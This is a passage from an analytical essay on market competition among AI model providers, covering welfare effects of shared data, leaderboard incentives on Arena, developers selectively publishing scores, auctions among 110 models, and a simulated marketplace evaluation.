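On the two-class task, whether ResNet50 or AlexNet was better for users also depended on the number of providers. ResNet50 was better with three or four, as its lower Bayes risk would suggest, but worse with five or eight.

These experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on hand-made data or unlimited predictors. But the providers are simulated, and evidence from real companies is indirect. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes, as the theory predicts, but shared training data could produce the same pattern without competition for users.

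### Can users tell who is right?

The argument depends on users being able to find the provider that is right for them. Suppose the three streaming services make the same choices as before, but listeners pick a service at random. Social loss is then the average of the three error rates, which is 0.467 with the poor data and 0.333 with the better data, so better data lower social loss in this case.

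The noisy-choice formula shows how good users have to be. Let q be the weight of a wrong service relative to a right one, so that q is 0 for perfect choice and 1 for random choice. With the poor data, music listeners have two right services and one wrong one, and talk listeners have one right and two wrong. Social loss is

S = 0.6 × q/(2 + q) + 0.4 × 2q/(1 + 2q)

With the better data, the first group's loss is also S, because it is the same market with the labels swapped. The second group's loss is 0.2 whichever service its members choose, because all three services make the same prediction for it. The total is S/2 + 0.1, which is more than S only if S is below 0.2, and that requires q to be below 1/4.

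The services' incentives change at the same point. When q is above 1/4 but below 1, a service that plays talk alone wins less than a third of the uninformed market, because too many talk listeners fail to find it. All three services then give the majority answer in every group, and social loss equals the Bayes risk, which falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

At q = 1/4, a user who faces one right and one wrong service picks the right one 80% of the time. In this example, better data therefore harms users who would pick the right one more than 80% of the time and helps those who would pick it less often. The CIFAR-10 experiments don't test this threshold, because Jagadeesan and colleagues set the noise so low that a user would pick a clearly wrong answer over a right one only about once in 22,000 choices.

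Eighty percent seems realistic for music, because listeners know within seconds whether they like what is playing. Jagadeesan and colleagues defend the assumption similarly, arguing that users may not know their label in advance but can try several providers and see which serves them best. This works for anything people use often and can judge for themselves, such as search results or a program that either runs or doesn't, but not for a legal or medical question that someone asks once and can't check. For such questions, people will pick a provider by reputation or by how confident its answers sound, and the average accuracy of the models they use is a reasonable guide to how well they are served. The effect is therefore most plausible where users are good judges.

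### Shared data, prices and menus

All the providers in the model get the better data at once. Jagadeesan and colleagues are thinking of companies that adapt the same pretrained model, so an improvement to it reaches all of them. They leave other cases to future work. In the streaming example, at least, the result doesn't depend on every service having the better data. If only one service learns to tell the two groups apart, then at equilibrium it plays talk to the first group and music to the second, while its rivals play music to everybody. The informed service has 47% of the market, and the same 10% of listeners go without what they want.

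Prices could matter more. Providers in the model don't set prices, but companies that sell identical products usually have to undercut one another, while the only service playing talk would not. Three music services might earn so little from the second group that one of them would do better by switching to talk and charging its listeners, which would restore variety. Those listeners might pay a lot, though, and social loss counts only their errors, not their spending.

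The model also requires each provider to give one answer to all users who look the same. Real streaming services offer a menu, and a service that offered both music and talk would remove the problem. The result fits best where a provider must choose one option, such as what plays first when the app opens or which answer appears at the top of the page.

### Platforms that choose among other companies' models

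Chatbots and image generators produce text and images rather than one of two labels, and the companies that offer them often didn't build them. The design service Canva, for example, includes Stable Diffusion, an image generator from another company. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes such markets in three layers: developers train models, platforms decide which model to offer, and users choose a platform. Each model has a quality score for each type of user. Users go to the platform whose model scores highest for their type, and platforms try to maximize the sum of their model's scores over the users they attract.

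Their main example has two platforms and two types of user, A and B, in equal numbers:

| Model | Score for A | Score for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
| 3 (new) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

When only models 1 and 2 exist, each platform takes a different one. Type A gets 0.90 and type B gets 0.80, so average welfare is 0.85. Then a developer releases model 3, which has the best average score. The platform with model 1 switches to model 3 because it keeps type A users and serves them slightly better, and welfare rises to 0.855. The other platform still has type B and earns 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. It would earn 0.42 if it also switched to model 3 and split all the users with its rival, so it switches. Type B's score drops to 0.77 and welfare falls to 0.84, lower than before model 3 was released.

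This is the same mechanism as in the streaming example, with a good all-rounder in place of better data. The loss is only about 1%, and Wei and colleagues chose the numbers to show that a loss is possible. They give another example, in which welfare falls because a third platform enters, but it contains a mistake. They assign a value of 0.200 to a market with three models and 0.215 to a market with only two of those models. But they define this value by the best score available to each user, so adding a model can't lower it.

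Their experiments are more favourable to competition. They made five variants of an image generator, each adjusted to favour certain CIFAR-10 classes, and invented six groups of users with different tastes. Welfare rose as the number of platforms went from one to six, though it never reached the best possible level. Adding a model that differed from the existing ones made the market more varied, but adding a close substitute for the leading model made the platforms more alike.

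### Tools that lose their lead in a crowd

The users of AI models sometimes also compete with one another, as when illustrators, marketers and job applicants use them to make things that have to stand out. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies this competition by assuming that an output is worth less to its producer the more rivals produce the same thing.

Suppose two producers can each make one of two products, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same one, they split its value. A lone producer would always make the more valuable one. With a rival, each makes it with probability 4/5 at equilibrium. Either product then earns its maker 1.8 on average, so neither producer gains by switching. The total value of the different products made is 3.6 on average, compared with 3 if both always made the more valuable one. If each made the more valuable product with probability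 3/5, the average total would be 3.8, the highest possible with identical strategies.

Raghavan proves that this pattern holds generally. More competitors make the output more varied, but still less varied than would be best for everyone. Similarly, in the formula of Jagadeesan and colleagues, having more providers makes it worthwhile to serve smaller minorities. Raghavan also proves that the total value at equilibrium is always at least half of the best possible.

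A tool that is better when one person uses it can win a smaller share of the market than a worse tool when many users compete with one another. Raghavan tested this with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish that begins with S. Six small language models played 25 rounds, and a seventh judged whether the answers were valid. In this test, players who gave the same valid answer split the point. Players could choose the model's temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, and so more varied, when it is raised.

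With a single player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi 3.5 only 68%, but Phi 3.5 overtook Llama 3.1 as the number of players grew. When up to 15 players could choose between the two models, a clear majority chose Phi 3.5 in the larger games. Llama 3.1's most common answer was usually valid, but when players raised the temperature to avoid duplicates, most of the additional answers were wrong, whereas Phi 3.5 could give a wider range of valid answers.

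Raghavan's theory assumes that players can't use prompts to change how a model ranks its possible answers. To test this, Raghavan ran each model at three temperatures with 11 prompts, some of which asked for answers that nobody else would think of. The rankings changed so little that an automatic method could group all the results correctly by model.

A company that chose between these small 2024 models by their accuracy on single answers would pick the wrong tool for a crowded market, even with a gap of 24 percentage points. This failure is different from falling welfare, because users in Raghavan's experiments did nearly as well at equilibrium as they could have.

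### A forum that loses its users

A new AI service can also do harm by weakening an alternative that people still need. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) model a chatbot that competes with a human question-and-answer forum such as Stack Overflow. The title refers to the finding that adding a road can make everyone's journey longer. The chatbot is excellent just after training and becomes less useful as its knowledge goes out of date. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it.

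In their worked example, a freshly trained chatbot is worth 3 to each user, and its value halves every round. The forum is worth 1 if everybody uses it and proportionally less if fewer people do. If the company trains the chatbot only once, users get 3 in the first round and about 1.4 in the second, but less than 0.4 by the fourth, because the chatbot is out of date and the forum has lost too many people to be very useful. After round 6, users' total benefit falls below what the forum alone would have given them.

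The company would instead choose the schedule that earns it the most money, which trains the chatbot in seven of the 20 rounds and leaves users better off than they would be without the chatbot. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off, because when the forum has become weak, a company can train rarely and still keep most of its users.

Better judgment by users protects them in this example, whereas in the streaming market it allows better data to hurt them. The example makes users' choices quite noisy, so over the long run about a third of them keep picking a chatbot that has become worthless, which stops the forum from recovering. More careful users would go back to the forum.

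### An auction among 110 models

All of these results show that welfare can fall, but most of them come from examples that researchers built to show it. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, gives a better idea of how much welfare a market might lose when its participants act strategically. In the market it models, AI agents bid for the right to answer each prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers, and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects minus its costs.

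Agents have a reason to bid less than their value, since otherwise they make no profit. If the best agent for a prompt lowers its bid too far, a worse one wins. In theory, an auction of this kind can lose up to 37% of the best possible welfare. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the loss is smaller when the best agent has a close rival. If the second-best agent's value is always at least a fraction α of the best agent's average value, the auction achieves at least

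(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the best possible welfare, where e is about 2.72. This is 63% with no such rival and 82% when α is one half.

They then simulated auctions with the recorded answers of 110 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost based on its size. The results were much better than the guarantee:

| How prompts reach models | Share of best possible welfare |
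|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% |
| Always the model with the best average | 78.1% |
| The best model for each of 20 types of prompt | 89.4% |
| Auction, at the worst equilibrium the researchers looked for | 98.8% |
| Auction, at a typical equilibrium | 99.2% |

Welfare was also usually above 95% of the best possible in smaller auctions among randomly chosen sets of 2, 5 or 10 models. The researchers also built four markets of four models each and looked for bad equilibria. The welfare loss was 0.4% with four similar chat models and 1.2% with four models that had different strengths. It was 5.1% with one strong generalist and three weaker models, because the generalist had little competition and could bid far below its value. Replacing one of the weaker models with a second generalist cut the loss to 0.8%.

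Similarity between the strongest models therefore helps in the auction, although it caused the harm in the streaming market. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 110 models are fixed, so the only harm the auction can do is to send prompts to the wrong one. It can't lead developers to build more similar models, which is how users lose out in the theory of Jagadeesan and colleagues. Each agent also has an estimate of its own chance of success on every prompt, so users don't have to find the right model themselves. Trivedi and colleagues leave users' gains out of the calculation by assuming that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them.

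Most importantly, the auction's 99.2% is a share of what these 110 models could achieve together. That maximum was an average value of 0.768 per prompt, where 1 would mean a correct answer that was certain and free. If every model fails on a prompt, the auction loses nothing by this measure, because no other choice of model would have done better. In the streaming market with the better data, an auction among the three services would score 100%, even though the same 10% of listeners would still go without.

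## Leaderboards and what they reward

The auction took its 110 models as given, but real developers keep changing their models, and many check their progress on the same leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The best known for language models is Arena, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI company uses it and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that consumers and investors also treat such rankings as evidence of quality. Developers therefore have good reason to build whatever ranks well, so the leaderboard influences the models it measures.

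### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and receives two answers from models whose names are hidden. She votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer to a rival's. A raw win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes together. It looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, and a win against a strong model then counts for more than a win against a weak one. On the usual scale, which comes from the Elo ratings of chess players, the ratings R translate into chances of winning like this:

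P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another beats it 64% of the time. The top models are closer than that. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

Ratings also depend partly on luck, because each is based on a limited number of votes. In a sample table for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1124, with a 95% interval from 1118 to 1131. A preview version with fewer votes has a wider interval, from 1082 to 1114. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst ranks these intervals allow.

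A vote records which answer the voter preferred but not by how much. Someone who finds one answer brilliant and the other useless casts the same vote as someone who finds both mediocre and slightly prefers one.

### When a worse model does harm

Donahue and Raghavan study what follows from this in a market with several tasks, such as coding and translation. Each model has a value for each task. For every task, the user picks a model by the noisy-choice formula and receives that model's value for the task. User welfare is the total value received across all tasks.

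With one task and one model worth 1, the user has no choice to make and gets 1. If a rival model worth 0 enters, then at β = 1 she picks the better model 73% of the time and gets nothing otherwise, so welfare falls to 0.73.

A rival model does the most harm when it is clearly worse than the better model but close enough in value that the user still sometimes picks it. The expected loss is the gap in value times the chance of picking the worse model. At β = 1, it peaks at 0.28, when the rival is about 1.28 worse. Improving a poor model can therefore leave the user worse off. Suppose the better model is worth 5. A rival worth 1 attracts 1.8% of choices, and the user gets 4.93 on average. If its developer raises its value to 4, it attracts 27% of choices, and the user's average falls to 4.73.

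A new model can lower user welfare even if its total value is higher than that of any existing model. Suppose one specialist is worth 2 on the first task and 0 on the second, and another is worth the reverse. At β = 1, total user welfare is 3.52. A new model worth 1.1 on both tasks has a total value of 2.2, compared with 2 for each specialist, but adding it lowers welfare to 3.17 because it draws users away from the better specialist for each task.

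These results don't depend on the exact formula. Donahue and Raghavan prove that improving a model can lower welfare under any rule in which the chance of picking a model is proportional to some smooth, increasing function of its value. They also prove that no continuous choice rule can prevent both harm from adding a model and harm from improving one, under two mild conditions: only the models' values affect users' choices, and improving one model never makes users more likely to pick another. If adding a model is never to lower welfare, users must never pick a model that is clearly the worst. But they must start to pick that model at some point as it improves, and under a continuous rule they do so while it is still the worst. Improving it further then lowers welfare.

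How worrying this is depends on why people pick the "worse" model. Donahue and Raghavan treat such choices as mistakes. Economists often interpret the noise in the logit formula as real differences in taste that the average value leaves out, in which case adding a model never makes users worse off. In the first example, adding the rival would then raise welfare from 1 to 1.31, because the 27% who pick it actually prefer it. Both interpretations predict the same choices, so data on choices can't show which is right. Mistakes seem more likely when people ask legal questions, and differences in taste when they want a certain tone in a birthday poem. The formula also assumes that users have no memory, but real users can stop using a model that repeatedly gives them bad answers.

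Choosing a model for each prompt can give better results than always using the same one. In February 2026, Arena released Max, a router that uses past votes to send each prompt to the model likely to answer it best. Donahue and Raghavan cite Arena's report that Max outscored every individual model, which would be impossible if one model were the best choice for every prompt.

### Copying can pay as well as specialising

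Suppose an incumbent is worth 2 on task one and 0 on task two, and a newcomer can divide a total value of 2 between the tasks as it likes. Its weighted win rate, the measure that Donahue and Raghavan propose, is the chance that users pick it times its value, added up over the tasks. At β = 1:

| Newcomer's values | Average win rate | Weighted win rate | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 (a copy) | 50% | 1 | 2 |
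| 1 and 1 | 50% | 1 | 2.46 |
| 0 and 2 (a specialist) | 50% | 1.76 | 3.52 |

The copy adds nothing for users, who already had 2. The specialist wins 88% of the choices on task two and 12% on task one, which again averages 50%. Every division gives exactly 50%, because whatever the newcomer gains on one task it loses on the other. A developer who cares only about win rate therefore has no reason to choose the division that is best for users.

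With a larger budget, the developer may have a reason to avoid it. Suppose the incumbent is worth 5 on both tasks, which gives users 10 in total:

| Newcomer's values | Average win rate | User welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 27% | 9.5 |
| 8 and 0 | 48% | 12.8 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 17.0 |

A newcomer with a total of 8 wins more often by specialising, since it can't beat the incumbent on both tasks. A newcomer with a total of 12 wins more often by spreading its effort, although users would still much prefer the specialist. No model can win more than 100% of the choices on a task, so any value beyond what it needs to win there doesn't raise its win rate.

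Donahue and Raghavan prove that if a newcomer's total value is high enough, it maximises its win rate only by winning equally often on every task. Against a single incumbent that is equally good at every task, a total value twice the incumbent's is always enough. To win equally often on every task, the newcomer has to lead such an incumbent by the same margin on each one, so it too ends up equally good at every task.

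Win rate has a similar effect on two developers who are improving existing models. One developer's gain in share on a task is the other's loss, so a small improvement there is worth the same to both, and both prefer to work on the task where they are most evenly matched. But users benefit most from one developer's improvement on the task where they benefit least from the other's.

### Paying for value

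Weighted win rate depends on how much each win is worth as well as the number of wins. In the first example, a specialist scores 76% higher on it than a copy does. Donahue and Raghavan prove that weighted win rate leads a newcomer to put all its value into a single task, and that users are strictly better off than under win rate whenever win rate would have led the newcomer to spread that value evenly across tasks.

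However, weighted win rate gives a developer no reason to decline a question rather than give a worthless answer. Both earn nothing, although a worthless answer can distract users. When two developers are improving existing models, weighted win rate can also lead to worse choices than win rate does. Donahue and Raghavan show that this happens only if one developer is so far behind on both tasks that any small improvement it makes lowers welfare.

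The case for extreme specialisation rests on the strong assumption that a developer can move value from one task to another without loss and accumulate it without limit. The researchers' own experiment shows how much this assumption matters. They used MT-Bench-101, which scores models out of 10 on each of 13 conversational tasks. They excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which outperformed the others on nearly every task, and imagined a strong newcomer with 120 points entering a market of the three weakest remaining models.

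The newcomer would maximise its win rate by scoring between 6 and 10 on every task, and its weighted win rate by scoring 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the thirteenth. The best plan for users was the same as the weighted plan, except that the newcomer would decline to answer on the thirteenth task. Users did better under both of these plans than under the win-rate plan, because the existing models already served the skipped task fairly well. But a model that does this well on twelve of thirteen tasks is hardly a specialist, so when scores have a ceiling, maximising the two measures leads to much more similar models than the theory suggests.

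Donahue and Raghavan also compared the measures for every pair of models in the benchmark, asking which task each developer would improve next. Weighted win rate never led to a worse result for users than win rate did.

Ranking models by weighted win rate would require a measure of how valuable each answer was. Voters could give one to five stars or a mark out of ten, but leaderboards use comparisons because people often score inaccurately. Two voters who like an answer equally may give it a seven and a nine, whereas a comparison needs only one person's opinion of two answers. Donahue and Raghavan concede that other mechanisms might work better if scores are too noisy or too expensive to collect. They add that specialisation may be undesirable if users can keep only a few models in mind.

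### A crowded top

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses two and a half years of Arena ratings to test whether win rate drives developers towards the same profile. It finds that models have drawn closer in overall level but have not become interchangeable.

They begin with a theory in which developers invest in several capabilities, such as maths and coding. Each developer's payoff is its chance of beating a rival, averaged over rivals and weighted across capabilities, minus the cost of its investment. Unlike in Donahue and Raghavan's theory, developers can differ in how well they turn investment into capability.

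In one example, developer 1 is four times as productive in the first capability as in the second, and the reverse is true of developer 2. At equilibrium, each invests only in its strength. The last unit it invests there returns 1/18, which equals its cost, while a unit invested in the other capability would return 1/36. If all developers are equally productive in everything, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. Developers whose productivity differs greatly can also build similar models, because the leaderboard applies the same weights to everyone. In another example, with weights of 35% and 65%, two very different developers produce capabilities in almost the same proportions.

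The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues used eight categories of prompt, including coding, maths and creative writing. For each developer's best model, they removed the effects of its overall strength and of the average rating in each category, so that only its relative strengths and weaknesses remained. These profiles were about as similar across developers as randomly shuffled profiles.

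Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. For example, Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in English. Coin flips would produce almost no such streaks, although some persistence is automatic because a developer's best model often stays the same from one quarter to the next. Developers' profiles became somewhat flatter later in the period, so specialisation has weakened but not disappeared.

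Meanwhile, the ratings converged between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. When developers replaced their best model, they improved most in the categories where they had been furthest behind. Each additional 10 points behind was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Chance can produce some of this pattern, because a model with an unluckily low rating seems both further behind and easier to improve on. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and estimated separately that luck alone would produce only about one point of extra improvement for each additional 10 points behind.

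This catching up is compatible with Donahue and Raghavan's model, in which developers prefer to work where they are evenly matched, because that preference is very weak when their models are close. A developer 100 points behind gains only 8% less from a small improvement than one that is level. The difficulty of improving therefore probably decides where developers work, and fixing a weakness is usually easier than extending a strength.

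Raman and colleagues studied which models people used on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many companies. They measured how widely usage was spread by the "effective number" of models, which is the number of equally popular models that would give the same concentration of usage. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic.

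This is good news for users, but it doesn't show what effect leaderboards have. There is no comparison group of developers who had no leaderboard to aim at, and companies also copy published methods, hire one another's staff and compete for the same customers. Raman and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation. Some of the convergence might also have more ordinary explanations. If more models enter each year, the tenth-best will be closer to the best even if the quality of entrants stays the same. Ratings also converge when voters' prompts become too easy to separate good models from excellent ones. And usage on OpenRouter could spread because it offers more models, or because its automatic routing distributes requests more widely. The data are evidence against the simplest prediction, that competition on one leaderboard must make all models alike, but developers might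 have specialised more without the leaderboard.

### What only one model can do

A leaderboard could also reward a model for being the best at something. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this in *Lost in Aggregation*, for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as a bank's records of its borrowers. A model's "irreplaceability" is the number of datasets on which it has the lowest average error and is significantly better than each of the other models.

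By this measure, nine of the 27 models on the TabArena leaderboard were irreplaceable on at least one of its 51 datasets. RealMLP, which ranked first when TabArena launched, was not irreplaceable on any dataset and matched the best performance on only two. It had ranked well because it rarely did badly. CatBoost did badly on many datasets but was unmatched on at least one.

The usual rankings favor models that do fairly well on every dataset over models that do best on some and badly on others. A hypothetical model that comes sixth on every dataset can take first place in the Elo ranking, while one that comes first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest doesn't reach the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five main measures. This makes sense for someone who has to use one model for everything. But someone who can test several models on her own data would gain nothing from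 the model that is always sixth and a great deal from the other.

In the table where the incumbent is worth 2 and 0, irreplaceability gives the copy a score of zero and the specialist a score of one. Tschalzev and colleagues suggest using it to expose new models that are little more than altered copies of the current best. Its weakness as a reward for developers is that the copy also reduces the original's score to zero. A developer can therefore lose all its credit because a rival copied its model. The measure also only counts datasets, so it doesn't reflect how many people need the advantage, and a small but consistent lead counts as much as an enormous one.

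### Many entries, one published score

A developer can also climb a leaderboard without building a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had been testing many versions of their models on Arena under code names and publishing only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

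Ratings are partly luck, so the highest of many scores is usually too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

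Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the leaderboard doesn't show that either is better. It estimated that 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, a benefit that shrinks to nothing as new votes come in, and said that any company may test as many versions as Arena has room for. The two sides disagree less than it seems. An extra 11 or 20 points barely changes how often a model wins, but it can raise the model several places when scores are close, and companies advertise their rankings.

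Arena has since changed its rules. The policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several private versions, but a score that includes pre-release votes counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes the benefit of a lucky score, but a company can still choose the version that voters find most pleasing. The Decoder quotes Arena's team as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

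That is reasonable as long as pleasing voters and helping users are the same thing. The Llama 4 release showed that they can differ, or at least that a company may think so. Meta entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), and Arena had to add the publicly available version separately. Under its current policy, Arena removes a model that was tested before release if the released version is different.

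Votes can also be used to train models. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. The result is still evidence that a model can get much better at the kind of prompt a leaderboard collects without getting much better in general.

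Fresh votes don't stop a company from gaining an advantage by openly entering near-copies of its model. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy benefits any company whose model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The benefit was greatest in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had at most about 30 votes. The simulations don't show that any company does this.

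Their remedy is to have each company rank its own models before the votes arrive. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its company ranked above it. If a company enters two copies of a model and the lower-ranked one gets lucky, the cap lowers its score to the other's, so the second copy brings no advantage. A company might sometimes have a reason to lie about the order. For instance, it might move a downloadable model that could win its own category above another model whose unlucky score could lower it. Hays and colleagues show that this incentive fades as votes accumulate, or disappears if the leaderboard applies the rule separately within each category.

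Win rate does make it harder to cheat by training a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place on a benchmark of 24 tasks with 4,507 models. The median model would need 22 tasks if the benchmark ranks models by average win rate, but only 13 if it ranks them by average score. Suppose the best score on a hard task is 60% without cheating. Under average score, a model that has memorised the answers gains a 40-point lead on that task, which can make up for weakness elsewhere. Under win rate, it gains almost no lead over the best models that weren't trained on the test questions, because they already win nearly all their comparisons on the task. Win rate gives this protection because it ignores the size of a victory, which is also why it rewards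 a copy as much as a specialist. A weighted win rate would count that size, so it would probably be easier to cheat.

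## A simulated market of AI systems

Visitors to Arena vote without knowing which models they are comparing, so a model's answers can't win or lose their loyalty. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi et al., 2026) proposes a test in which they can. In this "marketplace evaluation", simulated users choose a system, see how well it answers, and remember this when they next choose. The evaluation scores systems by how much traffic they attract and keep. The equilibrium models of competition describe where a market settles, while a simulation also tracks how it gets there, so the order in which systems arrive can matter.

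The proposal contrasts three designs:

- **One system, fixed queries.** This is the usual benchmark, which search researchers call the Cranfield paradigm. Every query goes to the system under test, so users have nowhere else to go.
- **Anonymous pairs.** This is Arena's design. People compare many systems but can't return to a favourite.
- **A market.** Users know which system they are choosing, and they come back or leave.

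The full framework also covers retrieval services, which look up documents for language models and compete for the models' custom, and routers, which direct requests. A user's benefit from an answer can include price and waiting time:

utility = a × quality − b × cost − c × delay

The weights a, b and c differ between users. The experiment that accompanies the proposal is much simpler and uses only quality.

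### Seven models and ten users

The experiment runs as follows:

1. Seven language models answer 500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Each gets an F-score, which combines the share of all questions it answers correctly with the share it gets right when it attempts an answer.
2. Six of the models enter a market with ten simulated users. At each step, five users receive one question each. They pick a model according to their current preferences, with a little random exploration.
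3. Each user then adjusts her preference for that model according to whether the answer was correct.
4. After 100 steps, or 500 questions, the seventh model enters, and the simulation continues for another 100 steps.

Kim, Salemi and colleagues ran this twice, once with Qwen3, the best model on the static test, as the late entrant and once with DeepSeek V3.2, an average one. They compared each model's results with its "fair share", the traffic it would get if traffic were proportional to F-scores.

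| Model | F-score | Fair share | Qwen3 late: before entry | Qwen3 late: after entry | DeepSeek late: before entry | DeepSeek late: after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | – | 36.0% | 51.6% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3% | 14.4% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 21.0% | 11.6% | – | 12.0% |
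| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 9.2% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 6.9% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| HHI | | 1,800 | 1,941 | 2,430 | 3,177 | 3,789 |

The bottom row is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the usual measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squared market shares, with shares in percent. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and four equal companies have 2,500. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classifies markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Even the market that Kim, Salemi and colleagues call lightly concentrated is above that threshold, but the threshold means little here because a market of six models can't have an HHI below 1,667.

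Qwen3 took 36% of the traffic when it entered late, and 58% over the same period when it had been there from the start. Both are above its fair share of 29%. Its late entry didn't reduce Kimi K2.5's share, and its whole 36% came from the five weaker models.

### What late arrival cost

The gap between 36% and 58% overstates the disadvantage of arriving late, because it compares Qwen3's first 500 questions as a late entrant with its second 500 as a founding member. In its first 500 questions as a founding member, Qwen3 had 51.6%, with one fewer rival. On that comparison, arriving late put it about 16 points behind. The simulation ends too soon to show whether it would have caught up.

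DeepSeek V3.2 shows no sign of a disadvantage from entering late. Its 12.0% share is only six questions out of 500 short of its fair share, and slightly more than the 11.6% it had in the same period as a founding member. This gives little support to the suggestion by Kim, Salemi and colleagues that a highly concentrated market makes it hard for a newcomer to reach the share its test score implies. Comparing the two versions also cannot separate the effect of concentration from that of model strength, because the strong model entered the less concentrated market and the average model entered the more concentrated one.

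Concentration rose after both entries, but there was no run without an entrant for comparison. In the DeepSeek version, Qwen3 gained six points while the entrant took twelve. The most likely reason is that users were still learning which model was best, in which case concentration would have risen without any entry. The changes in ranking before entry are also minor. DeepSeek overtook Llama 3.3, whose F-score is only 0.15 points higher, and GPT-OSS overtook Gemini 2.5 at the bottom of the table.

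### One run of each

Every share in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which is one question in 500. Averages over several runs would almost never all be multiples of 0.2%, so each version's shares must come from a single run.

With ten users, a single run is weak evidence. If every user settled completely on one model, the experiment would contain ten decisions rather than 500, and the gap between 36% and 58% would amount to about two users. The standard error of that gap would be about 22 points, as large as the gap. If users never settled and each choice were independent, it would be about 3 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two. Since the models' answers can be stored and reused, a thousand runs would take little more computation than one.

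Runs of other simulated markets can also differ widely. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), one provider's final share ranged from 7% to 81% over 50 runs covering five sets of rules and ten random histories. Much depended on when the provider had its first critical incident. Its share stayed below 48% when the incident came at round 7, but had already peaked at 61% to 77% when it came at round 20 or later. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which simulated a freight market, also found that concentration varied widely from one sampled market to another.

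### How much the updating rule decides

Kim, Salemi and colleagues describe only in general terms how users update their preferences, though they have released the software with its settings. The update rule matters a great deal. Two plausible kinds of user illustrate this, if we treat each F-score, read as a percentage, as the model's chance of answering correctly.

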